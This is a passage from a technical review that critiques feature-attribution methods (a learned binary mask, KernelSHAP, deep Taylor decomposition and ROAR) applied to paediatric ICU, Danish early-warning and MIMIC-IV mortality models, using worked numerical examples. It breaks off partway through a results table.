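In the first step, the computer finds a soft mask *m* with entries anywhere between 0 and 1. It leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

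$$\sum_t f_t(m\odot x)+\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,H(m>0.5,\;m)$$

The first term is the predicted risk, taken here as the sum over all hours. The second penalises each input that the mask removes. With the published λ₁ of 0.005, removing an input is worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk by more than 0.005. The mask would remove a heart rate change that adds 0.03 to the total, but would keep a magnesium change that adds 0.002. The third term, a cross-entropy, penalises mask entries near 0.5. It is about 0.11 for an entry of 0.9 and 0.51 for an entry of 0.6, so it pushes entries towards 0 or 1.

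The second step makes the mask binary by choosing one threshold per hour for all features. Suppose the soft mask has 0.02 for lactate, 0.31 for heart rate and 0.97 for temperature. A threshold of 0.02 removes only lactate, and 0.31 removes heart rate as well. If the first threshold leaves a risk of 0.08 and the second a risk of 0.03, the search picks the second, because the penalty for an extra zero at this stage is only 0.0001. The search works backwards from the last hour and stops when every hourly risk is below 0.05 or after three passes.

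A risk of almost 5% therefore counts as zero, although only 4% of the children died. In a quiet stay, the predicted risk may never reach 5%. The requirement of zero risk is then already met, and the penalties determine which inputs the mask removes. The phrase "the inputs that must be zeroed" is therefore accurate only for children whose predicted risk reached 5%.

The mask also treats joint effects differently from SHAP values. If the predicted risk is high only when heart rate and lactate have both risen, removing either one is enough to lower it. The smallest mask therefore removes one and gives the other no attribution, whereas SHAP values would split the attribution between them. If either rise alone would keep the risk high, the mask has to remove both. In the first case, a very small difference may determine which feature receives the attribution, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge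 that they have no theoretical guarantee of a unique solution. They add that a very slight change in an input could flip an entry of the mask, though averaging over many hours should smooth this out.

Since the inputs are changes, a mask can also create a history the child never had. Suppose the heart rate goes from 100 to 130 and back to 100, so the inputs are +30 and −30. If a mask removes the rise but keeps the fall, the remaining inputs imply a heart rate of 70.

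Anyone who wants to repeat the method would first have to settle which settings the group used, because the main text and the appendix differ:

| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂, the penalty on entries near the middle | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| *A*, the steepness of the curve that produces the soft mask | −5 | 5 |
| Reductions of the learning rate before stopping | 2 | 3 |

The first of these differs by a factor of 1,000. The sign of *A* also matters. The appendix starts the underlying variable at 1, so with *A* = 5 the search starts with a mask of 0.993, which keeps nearly all the inputs. With *A* = −5 the mask would start at 0.007, which removes nearly all of them.

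### KernelSHAP with zero as "no change"

At the time, the SHAP software could not handle recurrent networks properly. Ferreira (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks on multivariate time series*, showed that it treated each time step as a separate sequence of length one. This reset the network's memory at every step, and the SHAP values then did not add up to the prediction. Ferreira changed the code to pass the memory from one step to the next, after which the values added up correctly. Ho and colleagues used this modification.

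To explain the risk at a given hour, the adapted method keeps the memory the network has built up so far. It then runs KernelSHAP on that hour's 398 inputs, setting each input it treats as unknown to zero. The base value is therefore the prediction for an hour in which nothing changed.

Using a single reference of zero instead of a background sample saves a lot of computing time. In Ferreira's own project, on patients with the nerve disease ALS, explaining 183 patients took about 5 hours with a zero reference and would have taken an estimated 27 hours with 50 background patients. On a tiny invented dataset, the two choices gave similar feature rankings, with the top two features swapped. But Ferreira had scaled each feature around its mean, so zero stood for an average patient. In the Los Angeles data, zero stands for an average patient only in the first hour and for an unchanged patient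 after that. Ferreira's comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the choice of reference affects the Los Angeles results.

An auditor can use the mask to see which recorded changes kept the predicted risk above zero during the stay, and the KernelSHAP matrix to estimate how far the changes in a given hour moved the risk from what it would otherwise have been. The mask contains only evidence for death, but KernelSHAP attributions can also be negative.

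The KernelSHAP matrix assigns attributions only to the current hour's inputs. The model's memory holds the information from earlier hours, and its effect goes into the base value. For example, a child may be admitted in a very poor state and have a predicted risk of about 0.60 ever since. In a quiet hour on the third day, the base value is then about 0.60 and the attributions are close to zero, so the matrix for that hour does not show why the risk is 0.60.

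This matters more if the network reacts slowly to new information, as a similar network from the same hospital did. Ledbetter, Laksana and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Recurrent Neural Network Responsiveness to Acute Clinical Events*, describe a child whose creatinine rose sharply, a sign of failing kidneys. The network's predicted chance of survival fell only from 0.89 to 0.88 in that hour. They also trained a version that processes each new set of inputs five times before making a prediction, which fell from 0.75 to 0.71. When another child's coma score dropped from 7 to 4, the ordinary network's prediction fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the altered network's from 0.69 to 0.50. In both cases the ordinary network seemed to lag one to two hours behind.

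If the network that Ho and colleagues explained had a similar delay, KernelSHAP would miss most of such an event. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10, creatinine jumps in hour 5, and no other input changes for the next two hours:

| | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Hour 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Base value | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Attribution of creatinine | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

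The jump raised the risk by 0.08 in total, but creatinine receives only 0.01 of that. The other 0.07 goes into the base value, which does not appear in any pooled ranking. Masking avoids this problem because the network processes the whole masked record, so removing the jump in hour 5 lowers the risk in all three hours.

*TimeSHAP* (2020), which extends KernelSHAP to sequences, criticises Ho and colleagues for holding the memory fixed and varying only the latest inputs. Its method also varies earlier inputs and produces attributions for features, time steps and single entries of the matrix. In a test on a fraud-detection model, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, so more than half came from earlier events. The latest inputs could account for a quite different share in an intensive care model, but there is no reason to assume that it is close to 100%.

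### Pooling at three levels

Ho and colleagues first pool the hours of one child, over a window in which the predicted risk rises quickly. For a window from hour *tᵢ* to hour *t_f*, the average for feature *j* is

$$\bar a^{\,p}_j=\frac{1}{t_f-t_i}\sum_{t=t_i}^{t_f}\bigl|a^p_{j,t}\bigr|$$

and they divide all 398 averages by the largest. With KernelSHAP, the average is the typical size of the feature's effect on the risk. With the mask, whose entries are all 0 or 1, it is the share of hours in which the mask removed the feature.

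For a diagnosis group *S*, they calculate each feature's mean absolute attribution over whole stays, as defined earlier. This gives a list of 398 averages, $\bar a_S$.

As printed, the formulas for windows and for groups both divide by one hour too few, because a sum from the first hour to the last includes both. This makes no difference within a single window, where dividing by the largest average cancels the error. Across children, it gives short stays slightly too much weight, since the average for a 5-hour stay comes out 25% too high and the average for a 100-hour stay only 1%.

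They calculate the same average for everyone without the diagnosis, written *Sᶜ*, scale both lists of 398 averages to length 1, and subtract:

$$\tilde a_S=\frac{\bar a_S}{\lVert\bar a_S\rVert}-\frac{\bar a_{S^c}}{\lVert\bar a_{S^c}\rVert}$$

The results are the relative attribution features. Ho and colleagues read a positive value as a sign that the feature matters more to the predictions for children with the diagnosis than for other children. The scaling makes that reading unsafe, as two features are enough to show:

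| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution, with the diagnosis | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean attribution, without it | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Scaled, with the diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Scaled, without it | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Relative attribution feature | −0.35 | 0.48 | |

Feature 1 has the same mean attribution in both groups but scores −0.35, because feature 2 has a larger share of the total in the first group. Similarly, extra attribution for antibiotics in sepsis would lower the score for heart rate even if the model used heart rate as it does elsewhere. The scaling also hides differences in overall strength, so if every attribution were twice as large in one group as in the other, every relative attribution feature would be zero. Publishing the unscaled means beside the scaled differences would solve both problems.

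For the last level, the whole unit, Ho and colleagues average the absolute attributions over all 2,008 test encounters and again divide by the largest value. They compare the resulting list to the weights of a logistic regression. Unlike a mean absolute attribution, however, a regression weight gives the direction and size of the effect of a given change in the input.

### Two children whose risk rose

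The group illustrates the first level with two children who died. One was an infant with whooping cough, pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe failure of the lungs. The other was a three-year-old girl with continuous seizures caused by bleeding inside the skull, who also had the syndrome. Both children's predicted risk rose from low to high within about 15 hours.

For the infant, the leading features included exhaled carbon dioxide, blood oxygen, breathing rate, temperature and five blood gas measurements. For the girl, pressure inside the skull ranked third and the pressure that drives blood through the brain ranked fifth. These differences fit the two illnesses and are the best evidence in the study that the matrices contain something specific to the patient. But the methods attributed the rise to 177 features in the infant and 188 in the girl, nearly half the inputs.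 With lists that long, a reader can almost always find something that fits the diagnosis, so only the order of the features is informative.

Ho and colleagues chose these children because each had a single period of rising risk, which made the results easier to interpret. They chose two more children, both survivors, for the same reason. One was a 16-year-old with a curved spine and cerebral palsy, whose average lactate rose from 9.2 to 24.5 mg/dL, and both methods picked out lactate. Here the leading features had little to do with the diagnosis and reflected critical illness in general. The four examples don't show how well the averages work for patients who deteriorate and recover several times, which is common in intensive care.

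### Sepsis and brain tumours

The study's diagnosis groups are 122 patients with sepsis and 112 with a brain neoplasm, or tumour. The study reports the ten features with the highest relative attribution under each method and focuses on those that are positive under both.

Ho and colleagues count 13 of the 15 features for sepsis as consistent with clinical expectations: five antibiotics, three blood counts, central venous pressure, the presence of a central venous line, diastolic blood pressure, dopamine (which raises blood pressure) and the steroid hydrocortisone. For brain tumours they count five: two measurements of pressure and blood flow in the brain, a drain for brain fluid, the steroid dexamethasone, and ranitidine, which reduces stomach acid. The total number of features for brain tumours is twelve in the results section but eleven in the discussion, so the share that fits is either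 42% or 45%.

Ho and colleagues judged the fit qualitatively, by comparing the features with textbook descriptions of each disease. A textbook chapter on sepsis covers many signs and treatments, and they had not written down in advance which features would count as a match. They say the features that did not match reflect critical illness in general, which a mortality model ought to pick up, and call this reassuring. That is a fair description of the model, but if both specific and unspecific features count in the method's favor, hardly any result could have counted against it. A stricter test would ask clinicians to match unlabeled feature lists to the diagnoses.

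The textbook comparison has a second problem. Ho and colleagues take the plausible results as a sign that the network used its inputs sensibly and that the two methods correctly showed how it used them, but a plausible list can't establish both at once. An explanation method that tends to favour clinically familiar features would produce a plausible list even from a bad model, and a strange list could result from a flaw in either the model or the method.

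They also find it remarkable that disease-specific features appear although the model never receives a diagnosis. But the doctors knew the diagnosis, and the record of what they did reveals it. Eight of the 13 sepsis features are treatments or devices, counting the central line. Most children who receive meropenem have a known or suspected serious infection, and a drain for brain fluid suggests a brain problem.

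### What the antibiotics may mean

The most serious objection, which Ho and colleagues raise themselves, is that the relative attribution features may simply reflect that doctors give antibiotics to sepsis patients more often than to others. They propose comparing the features with how often staff measured each variable or gave each treatment, but leave this for future work.

The way they coded the inputs makes the problem easy to see. An input of zero can't be marked by the mask, and with a zero reference its exact SHAP value is also zero. So an antibiotic can earn an attribution only in hours when its input changes, and its average over a stay is

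$$\bar a_j=c_j\times s_j$$

where *c* is the share of hours in which the input changed and *s* is the average size of the attribution in those hours. Suppose the input for vancomycin changes in 6% of the hours of sepsis patients and in 1% of the hours of other patients, and that each change moves the predicted risk by 0.02 in both groups. The averages are 0.0012 and 0.0002. The sixfold difference comes entirely from prescribing, as in the invented antibiotic example.

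An auditor who has the attribution matrices could easily do the missing check by reporting *c* and *s* separately for each group. If only *c* differed, the antibiotics would be markers of who has sepsis. If *s* differed too, the model would be reacting more strongly to the drug in sepsis patients, and the auditor could look for a reason, such as a difference in severity.

Ho and colleagues also describe relative attribution features as similar to the risk factors found in traditional clinical research. But a risk factor is associated with a worse outcome, usually after adjustment for other variables. A feature can score highly with KernelSHAP even if it mostly lowered the predicted risk, because the averages drop the signs.

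### The whole unit

Across all 2,008 test encounters, the two methods share 39 of their top 50 features, whereas two random choices of 50 from 398 would share about six. The methods are less independent than this overlap suggests, because both explain the same network on the same patients and remove an input by setting it to zero. Both averages also rise with the number of hours in which a feature changes, and staff record vital signs far more often than most laboratory tests. The methods will therefore tend to agree on frequently recorded features even if one of them misrepresents the model.

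The counts by type show where they disagree:

| Type of feature | KernelSHAP top 50 | Learned Binary Mask top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and bedside observations | 30 | 32 |
| Laboratory results | 5 | 12 |
| Interventions | 4 | 2 |
| Drugs | 10 | 4 |
| Demographics and other fixed traits | 1 | 0 |

The paper gives the 12 laboratory results as 23% of the 50 features, but the correct figure is 24%. The table also implies that at least nine of the 11 features that only KernelSHAP selected are drugs, interventions or fixed traits, and that at least nine of the 11 that only the mask selected are vital signs or laboratory results. Although the two lists agree on 78% of features, an auditor who wants to know how much the model relies on treatment, the most important question for deployment, would count 14 features with one method and six with the other.

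Ho and colleagues explain the gap by how the methods handle zeros. Drug inputs are zero for long periods. The mask ignores zeros, but they write that KernelSHAP can give a zero input a non-zero attribution. In their illustration, an adrenaline dose that stays the same receives 0.20 of a total difference of 0.30. This doesn't fit their own version of KernelSHAP. If the dose has not changed, its input is zero whether the method treats it as known or unknown. The prediction is therefore the same in both cases, whichever other inputs are known, and the exact SHAP value is zero. Ferreira lists this property of SHAP values as missingness.

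If the attributions for unchanged drugs were different from zero, the likely cause is estimation error. According to the paper, the usual number of samples is twice the number of features times the number of hours, plus 2,048. For a stay of 100 hours, that gives the regression about 816 samples per hour to estimate 398 attributions. Taking absolute values then turns the errors into apparent importance. The extra drugs could also appear without any error, because a rare change of dose may move the risk a great deal, and KernelSHAP measures the size of the effect while the mask counts every change as 1. The group could distinguish the two explanations by averaging the KernelSHAP attributions of all inputs that were exactly zero, since any average above zero would be error.

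Some measurements also appear in several rows. The 398 features include four versions of blood pH, which differ by where staff took the sample, and both "lactate" and "lactic acid". Ranking the rows separately can make such a measurement look less important than one with a single row. Adding up the related attributions in each hour, before taking absolute values, would make the ranking fairer.

### Drugs in the unstable hours

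Drugs and interventions were among the leading features in the short windows of rising risk, but they contributed little to the average over the whole unit. Ho and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because about 96% of the patients survived and most were stable for most of their stay, during which time their treatment rarely changed.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one child stays in the ICU for 100 hours, including a 15-hour crisis. Adrenaline has a mean absolute attribution of 0.10 during the crisis and 0.001 in the other hours, while heart rate has 0.05 and 0.02. Another 24 children never have a crisis, and their mean absolute attributions are 0.001 for adrenaline and 0.02 for heart rate.

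| Hours in the average | Adrenaline | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| The whole stay of that child | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| All 25 children | 0.0016 | 0.020 |

Adrenaline is twice as important as heart rate during the crisis and about a thirteenth as important across the unit. Both figures are correct for the hours they cover. But a hospital would use the model to detect crises, and the unit-wide average comes almost entirely from hours without a crisis.

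The explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it. The windows come from four selected children, who may have received more drugs than most patients. One could check by pooling only the windows of rising risk from the whole test set and seeing whether drugs move up the ranking. Ho and colleagues consider time windows the most promising bedside use of their methods, since a clinician could select a period of deterioration and see which changes contributed to it. KernelSHAP would be fast enough for this, taking a median of just under a minute per patient, compared with 4.6 minutes for the mask.

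To support the unit-wide ranking, they cite their earlier study, in which leaving out drugs and interventions reduced the AUC little or not at all. That result shows that a model can predict mortality well from physiology alone, but the present network has access to drugs and may rely on them even when other inputs would have served as well.

### Open checks and later work

Ho and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that they had not tested whether the attributions stay the same when the settings of the two methods change, the network is retrained, or the inputs vary slightly. They also had not tried the mask on other datasets, tasks or models. Resampling patients would be the obvious addition for the diagnosis groups, since 122 encounters at the unit's average death rate would include only about five deaths. The actual number of deaths in sepsis may well be higher,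 but a few very ill children could still account for much of the average.

In a later study, *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021) also explained the predictions of a recurrent network for intensive care mortality. Their model uses vital signs and laboratory observations, so their results cannot confirm or refute the findings on antibiotics and other drugs.

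A direct replication needs detailed records from another children's unit, and few are available to outside researchers. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed ten studies based on one such source, anonymised records from 2010 to 2018, and noted that the shortage of shareable data on children has held the field back. If these records include enough hourly detail on drugs, researchers could train a similar network on them and check whether the same features stand out in sepsis after adjusting for how often staff gave each drug.

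## The Danish early warning score, averaged over patients who fell ill

*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes xAI-EWS, an explainable AI early warning score that predicts sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury in adults at Danish hospitals. Lauritsen and colleagues averaged attributions only over patients who had the illness being predicted, whereas Ho and colleagues pooled them over both children who lived and children who died.

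### The model and its accuracy

The data cover all 163,050 inpatient admissions of 66,288 adults from four municipalities between 2012 and 2017. They come from whole hospitals, not only intensive care. Specialists in emergency medicine chose 33 clinical parameters (six vital signs and 27 laboratory results) to keep the model simple enough for doctors and engineers to discuss. The parameters don't include drugs, so the model can't use an antibiotic order directly, as the Los Angeles network could.

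The definitions of the illnesses still depend partly on treatment. Sepsis is defined by a sample of body fluid, a course of antibiotics and signs of failing organs. Lung injury counts as present once staff start breathing support through a mask, because the oxygen measurements for a better definition were missing. The lung model therefore predicts a doctor's decision to start breathing support as well as the disease. Kidney injury is defined by a rise in creatinine, which is also one of the 33 inputs.

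The model is a temporal convolutional network that takes in a matrix of 24 hours by 33 parameters. It slides small filters along the hours, and each filter combines four values from the current hour and earlier ones. Later filters skip hours, which extends their reach to the whole window. The network then averages the filters' outputs over time and computes a score for the illness, which a final softmax step converts to a probability. Unlike the Los Angeles network, it uses no information from before the window, so every measurement that affects a prediction appears in the attribution matrix.

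Lauritsen and colleagues tested the models at several intervals before the illness began:

| | Share of admissions | AUC at onset | AUC 24 hours before | Precision-recall area at onset | Precision-recall area 24 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Acute lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

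The precision-recall area is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds from strict to lenient. Random guessing would give a value close to the share of admissions with the illness. For sepsis predicted a day ahead, the AUC was a respectable-looking 0.80, but about 92 in 100 alarms were false on this average.

### How deep Taylor decomposition divides a score

Lauritsen and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition rather than SHAP values. Montavon, Bach and colleagues developed the method for image recognition in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It starts from the network's output score and works backwards, dividing the amount assigned to each neuron among the neurons that feed it, until the whole score has been divided among the inputs. These amounts are called relevance, and an input's relevance is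 its attribution.

Write *a* for a neuron's activation, *w* for the weight of a connection and *R* for relevance. xAI-EWS uses the rule on the left for all layers except the first, and the rule on the right for the step from the first layer to the inputs:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i\,w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k a_k\,w_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j\qquad\qquad R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ij}^{2}}{\sum_k w_{kj}^{2}}\,R_j$$

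The plus sign means that negative weights count as zero. In both rules the fractions add up to 1, so no relevance is lost.

Take a toy network with three inputs, each equal to 1 for the patient in question, and three hidden neurons that output zero whenever their sum is negative:

- A = 2 × breathing rate + 1 × pulse = 3
- B = 2 × pulse − 1 × breathing rate = 1
- C = 1 × blood pressure = 1

The score is A + B − C = 3. Propagating it backwards gives C nothing, because C's weight is negative. A and B contribute 3 and 1, so A receives three quarters of the score, 2.25, and B receives 0.75. Each then divides its relevance in proportion to its squared weights. A's weights are 2 for breathing rate and 1 for pulse, so it passes 80% to breathing rate and 20% to pulse. B passes 20% to breathing rate and 80% to pulse. Breathing rate ends up with 1.80 + 0.15 = 1.95 and pulse with 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05,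 which add up to the original score of 3.

Other methods divide the same score quite differently:

| | Deep Taylor, as in xAI-EWS | Gradient × input | SHAP value, zero reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 1.95 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pulse | 1.05 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Setting the pulse to zero lowers the score from 3 to 1, while setting the breathing rate to zero lowers it only to 2. The pulse matters more by that test, yet deep Taylor decomposition ranks breathing rate first. It also gives blood pressure no relevance, although blood pressure is lowering the score. The weights were chosen to make the disagreement visible, so they do not indicate how often it occurs in xAI-EWS. But they do show that conserving the total does not guarantee a correct ranking. As Montavon and colleagues point out, giving every input an equal share, or giving the first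 input everything, would also conserve the total.

The odd result for breathing rate comes from the reference point. The "Taylor" in the name refers to comparing each neuron with a nearby point where its relevance is zero, called a root. For B, the nearest root is a breathing rate of 1.2 and a pulse of 0.6. The patient's breathing rate is lower than that and has a negative weight in B, so the method counts it as raising B. The root differs between neurons and between patients, so an auditor has no common background against which to compare all the attributions.

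Lauritsen and colleagues call this a sound theoretical framework, but Sixt and Landgraf disagree. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that the theory can justify any explanation if the roots may depend on the input, and that the method amounts to gradient × input if the roots stay fixed.

A second objection is that the rule that ignores negative weights multiplies only non-negative numbers, so the pattern it produces depends less and less on the later layers as it passes back through the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that in an image network the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Their tests used image networks, most of them much deeper than xAI-EWS, and the effect builds up more slowly in convolutional layers, so it may be mild here. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in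 Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such methods, arguing that they can agree reliably with occlusion even though randomising the network's weights hardly changes their results. That would partly reassure a doctor who wants to know which measurements stand out, but an auditor could still miss a fault in the final layers. Replacing the last layer of xAI-EWS with random weights and recomputing the ranking would show whether the problem affects this model, but Lauritsen and colleagues don't report such a test.

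### The population ranking

For each illness, the researchers computed the relevance of every parameter at every hour for the patients who had it, then averaged the results. When the score is positive, these rules assign only positive or zero relevance, so values do not cancel in the average the way SHAP values can. But the ranking therefore omits evidence against the illness, such as the blood pressure in the toy network.

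The ten leading parameters, grouped by type and not by rank, are these:

| | Vital signs | Laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Breathing rate, pulse, oxygen saturation | Albumin, C-reactive protein, glucose, haemoglobin, platelets, potassium, white blood cells |
| Acute kidney injury | None | Albumin, bicarbonate, creatinine, filtration rate, two haemoglobin measurements, platelets, potassium, sedimentation rate, sodium |
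| Acute lung injury | Breathing rate | Albumin, C-reactive protein, creatinine, glucose, haemoglobin, platelets, potassium, sedimentation rate, sodium |

Most of this looks sensible, but some of it was almost inevitable, because creatinine defines kidney injury and laboratories estimate the filtration rate from creatinine. If the ranking describes the model at onset, the 24-hour window may already contain the rise in creatinine that makes the patient a case. The lung list is more surprising because it lacks oxygen saturation. Doctors consider oxygen levels when they start breathing support, so an auditor would want to know whether the model makes little use of them or the method failed to show that it uses them.

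Lauritsen and colleagues also illustrate each illness with a single patient, for whom they list the same leading parameters as for everyone with the illness, with at most one exception. They may have chosen typical patients. But the rule for the first layer would also tend to produce this similarity, since it distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which are the same for every patient, and doesn't use the patient's own values. Counting how many of the top ten parameters any two patients share would show how individual these explanations are.

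The average counts all hours equally. Every window lasts 24 hours, so long stays don't outweigh short ones, but averaging removes the timing. A parameter with a relevance of 0.24 in the last hour and none before has the same mean, 0.01, as one with a relevance of 0.01 in every hour. The first pattern might reflect a sudden collapse and the second a chronic condition. Lauritsen and colleagues noticed that recent values had more relevance in their sepsis patient, and they acknowledge that the population view leaves out such variation.

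### High scores dominate the average

A patient's relevance values add up to the model's score, so patients with higher scores have more total relevance. Lauritsen and colleagues point this out and treat it as useful information about the model's confidence, which it is when explaining a single patient's score. But when relevance is averaged over patients, those with high scores influence the result far more than those with low scores.

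Suppose 40 patients have sepsis. The model gives ten of them a score of 4, mostly because of their breathing rate, and the other 30 a score of 0.5, mostly because of low albumin:

| | Breathing rate | Albumin |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance in each of the 10 high-scoring patients | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Relevance in each of the 30 low-scoring patients | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean relevance over all 40 | 0.825 | 0.55 |
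| Mean share of each patient's score | 34% | 66% |

Breathing rate comes first in the population ranking, although albumin matters more in three quarters of the patients. Low-scoring patients are the ones the model is likely to miss, and a patient with a score of zero would add nothing to any parameter's average. The ranking therefore mainly describes the cases the model detects easily. Averaging each parameter's share of a patient's score, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, would put albumin first but hide how strongly the model responded. Publishing separate rankings for high, medium and low scores would avoid having to choose between the two methods.

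A higher illness score also doesn't always mean a higher predicted risk. Relevance starts from the illness score before the softmax, which combines it with a score for no illness to give the risk. A patient with an illness score of 4 and a no-illness score of 4 has a predicted risk of 50%, while a patient with scores of 2 and 0 has a risk of 88%. There is twice as much relevance to distribute for the first patient, despite the lower risk.

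### False alarms are left out

Averaging only over patients who had the illness removes every false alarm from the ranking. Imagine 1,000 admissions, of which 24 involve sepsis. The model raises 100 alarms, 20 of them correct, and misses the other four cases, whose scores are near zero. Suppose the false alarms come mainly from high glucose, perhaps in people with diabetes and no infection:

| | Breathing rate | Glucose |
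|---|---|---|
| Relevance in each of the 20 correct alarms | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance in each of the 80 false alarms | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean over the 24 sepsis patients | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Mean over all 100 alarms | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The ranking for sepsis patients puts breathing rate well ahead, which would reassure doctors, but most alarms staff would see on the ward would be about glucose. Given the precision-recall areas in the Danish study, false alarms would outnumber correct ones at many thresholds, so an audit has the most to find among the false alarms.

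Selecting by outcome also doesn't match how a hospital would use the model. When an alarm sounds, nobody knows yet whether the patient will develop sepsis, and the doctor needs to know what usually triggers such alarms. An average over all patients above the alarm threshold shows this. An auditor who has the outcomes can then split these patients into correct and false alarms and compare the two groups' averages. Lauritsen and colleagues could have done this, because their test data include the patients without the illness.

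### A comparison with mortality models

Na Pattalung and colleagues did include patients without the outcome. They trained their recurrent networks on 23 inputs from three American intensive care databases, reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91, and averaged SHAP values over test patients who died and who survived. (They write that xAI-EWS used SHAP, but it borrowed only the design of SHAP's plots.) Platelets, blood urea nitrogen and glucose were the top three laboratory results in all three databases. But breathing rate ranked first among the seven vital signs in eICU, which covers many hospitals, and second to last in both versions of MIMIC, which cover only one. Na Pattalung and colleagues suggest that the frequent monitor readings in eICU captured breathing better than hourly checks by nurses. If so, the ranking reflects how a hospital measures its patients as well as how ill they are, and a hospital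 could not assume that another's ranking applies to its own ward. The hours they chose also end at death for one group and at discharge for the other, so the model learned to tell dying patients from those ready to leave. The averages don't show what it would rely on in the middle of a stay, when the outcome is still open.

### The claim about trust

Lauritsen and colleagues write that the population view can "facilitate transparency and, thereby, induce trust" by giving clinicians insight into how the model works. They measured the accuracy of the predictions thoroughly, with five rounds of testing on separate patients and comparisons with three other warning scores. For the explanations, they report only that specialists in emergency medicine inspected them. The paper gives no ratings, no comparison with another explanation method, and no measure of whether anyone's trust changed. They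 suggest a study with a rating scale as future work.

The inspection was not an independent check either. The developers discussed interim results with emergency doctors throughout, to make sure the models learned some relationships already accepted in medicine. Doctors had also picked the 33 parameters, so almost any ten of them would have looked reasonable. Na Pattalung and colleagues compared their rankings with published studies instead, which has the same weakness as Ho and colleagues' comparison with textbooks. They found support in the literature for the high rank of breathing rate in eICU, but did not count its low rank in MIMIC against the method.

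Research Outreach's *xAI-EWS* (October 2020), a feature the Danish team approved, goes further and says that doctors "fully understand why the algorithm has calculated a risk". The ranking can't support that claim because it leaves out evidence against the illness, the timing of the measurements and all the false alarms. A fairer test would be to train a second model with a deliberate fault, such as a strong reliance on glucose, and see whether doctors shown both rankings can tell which model to reject.

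## The Boston ICU mortality models, compared by ethnicity, sex, age and insurance

*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) examines whether models that predict death in hospital treat some people unfairly. It groups patients by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance, whereas Lauritsen and colleagues grouped them by illness. Meng, Trinh and colleagues trained five networks and compared eleven attribution methods. They also compared each group's average attributions with the models' accuracy and the treatment that patients received.

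### The patients and the models

The data come from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database also used in the sepsis study of 27 comorbidity groups. It is a standard source for intensive care research. In *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026) counted 1,150 articles on it from 2021 to 2024 and found that mortality was their most common keyword.

Meng and colleagues kept each patient's first intensive care stay if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days and had at least 24 hours of records. This left 43,005 stays, and about 7% of the patients died in hospital. The models receive 24 hours of data with 164 features: 122 clinical measurements and settings, 33 chronic conditions, 5 demographic features and 4 details of the admission. Each patient appears once and every matrix covers 24 hours, so repeated or long stays don't distort the averages.

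The researchers filled gaps in the data by copying earlier or later values, so a single lactate result from hour 10 can fill the whole row. An attribution at hour 2 may then reflect a blood test that was not taken until hour 10. They also derived the chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign after discharge. A model used at the bedside would not have these codes 24 hours into a stay, so the study may overstate both the models' accuracy and the importance of chronic conditions.

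The AUC ranged from 0.901 for AutoInt, which receives only summaries of each measurement, such as its minimum and maximum, to 0.955 for IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network that also outputs importance weights for its inputs. An ordinary LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer (a network that relates all the hours to one another directly) scored between 0.928 and 0.939.

### Ranking the methods without a known right answer

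Nobody knows which inputs a network really relies on, so there is no answer key for grading attribution methods. Meng and colleagues used a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed for image recognition. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for every patient and rank the entries of each matrix by size.
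2. Replace the top 10% of each patient's entries with the feature's average in the training data.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on altered test data.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the method's ranking. Retraining is necessary because a model can fail on altered data just from unfamiliarity. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large image collection. The original network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images still reached 64%. Most of the original network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing information.

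The table gives the area under the plot of AUC against the share of entries removed. This is roughly the average AUC over all levels of removal, and lower values are better.

| | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
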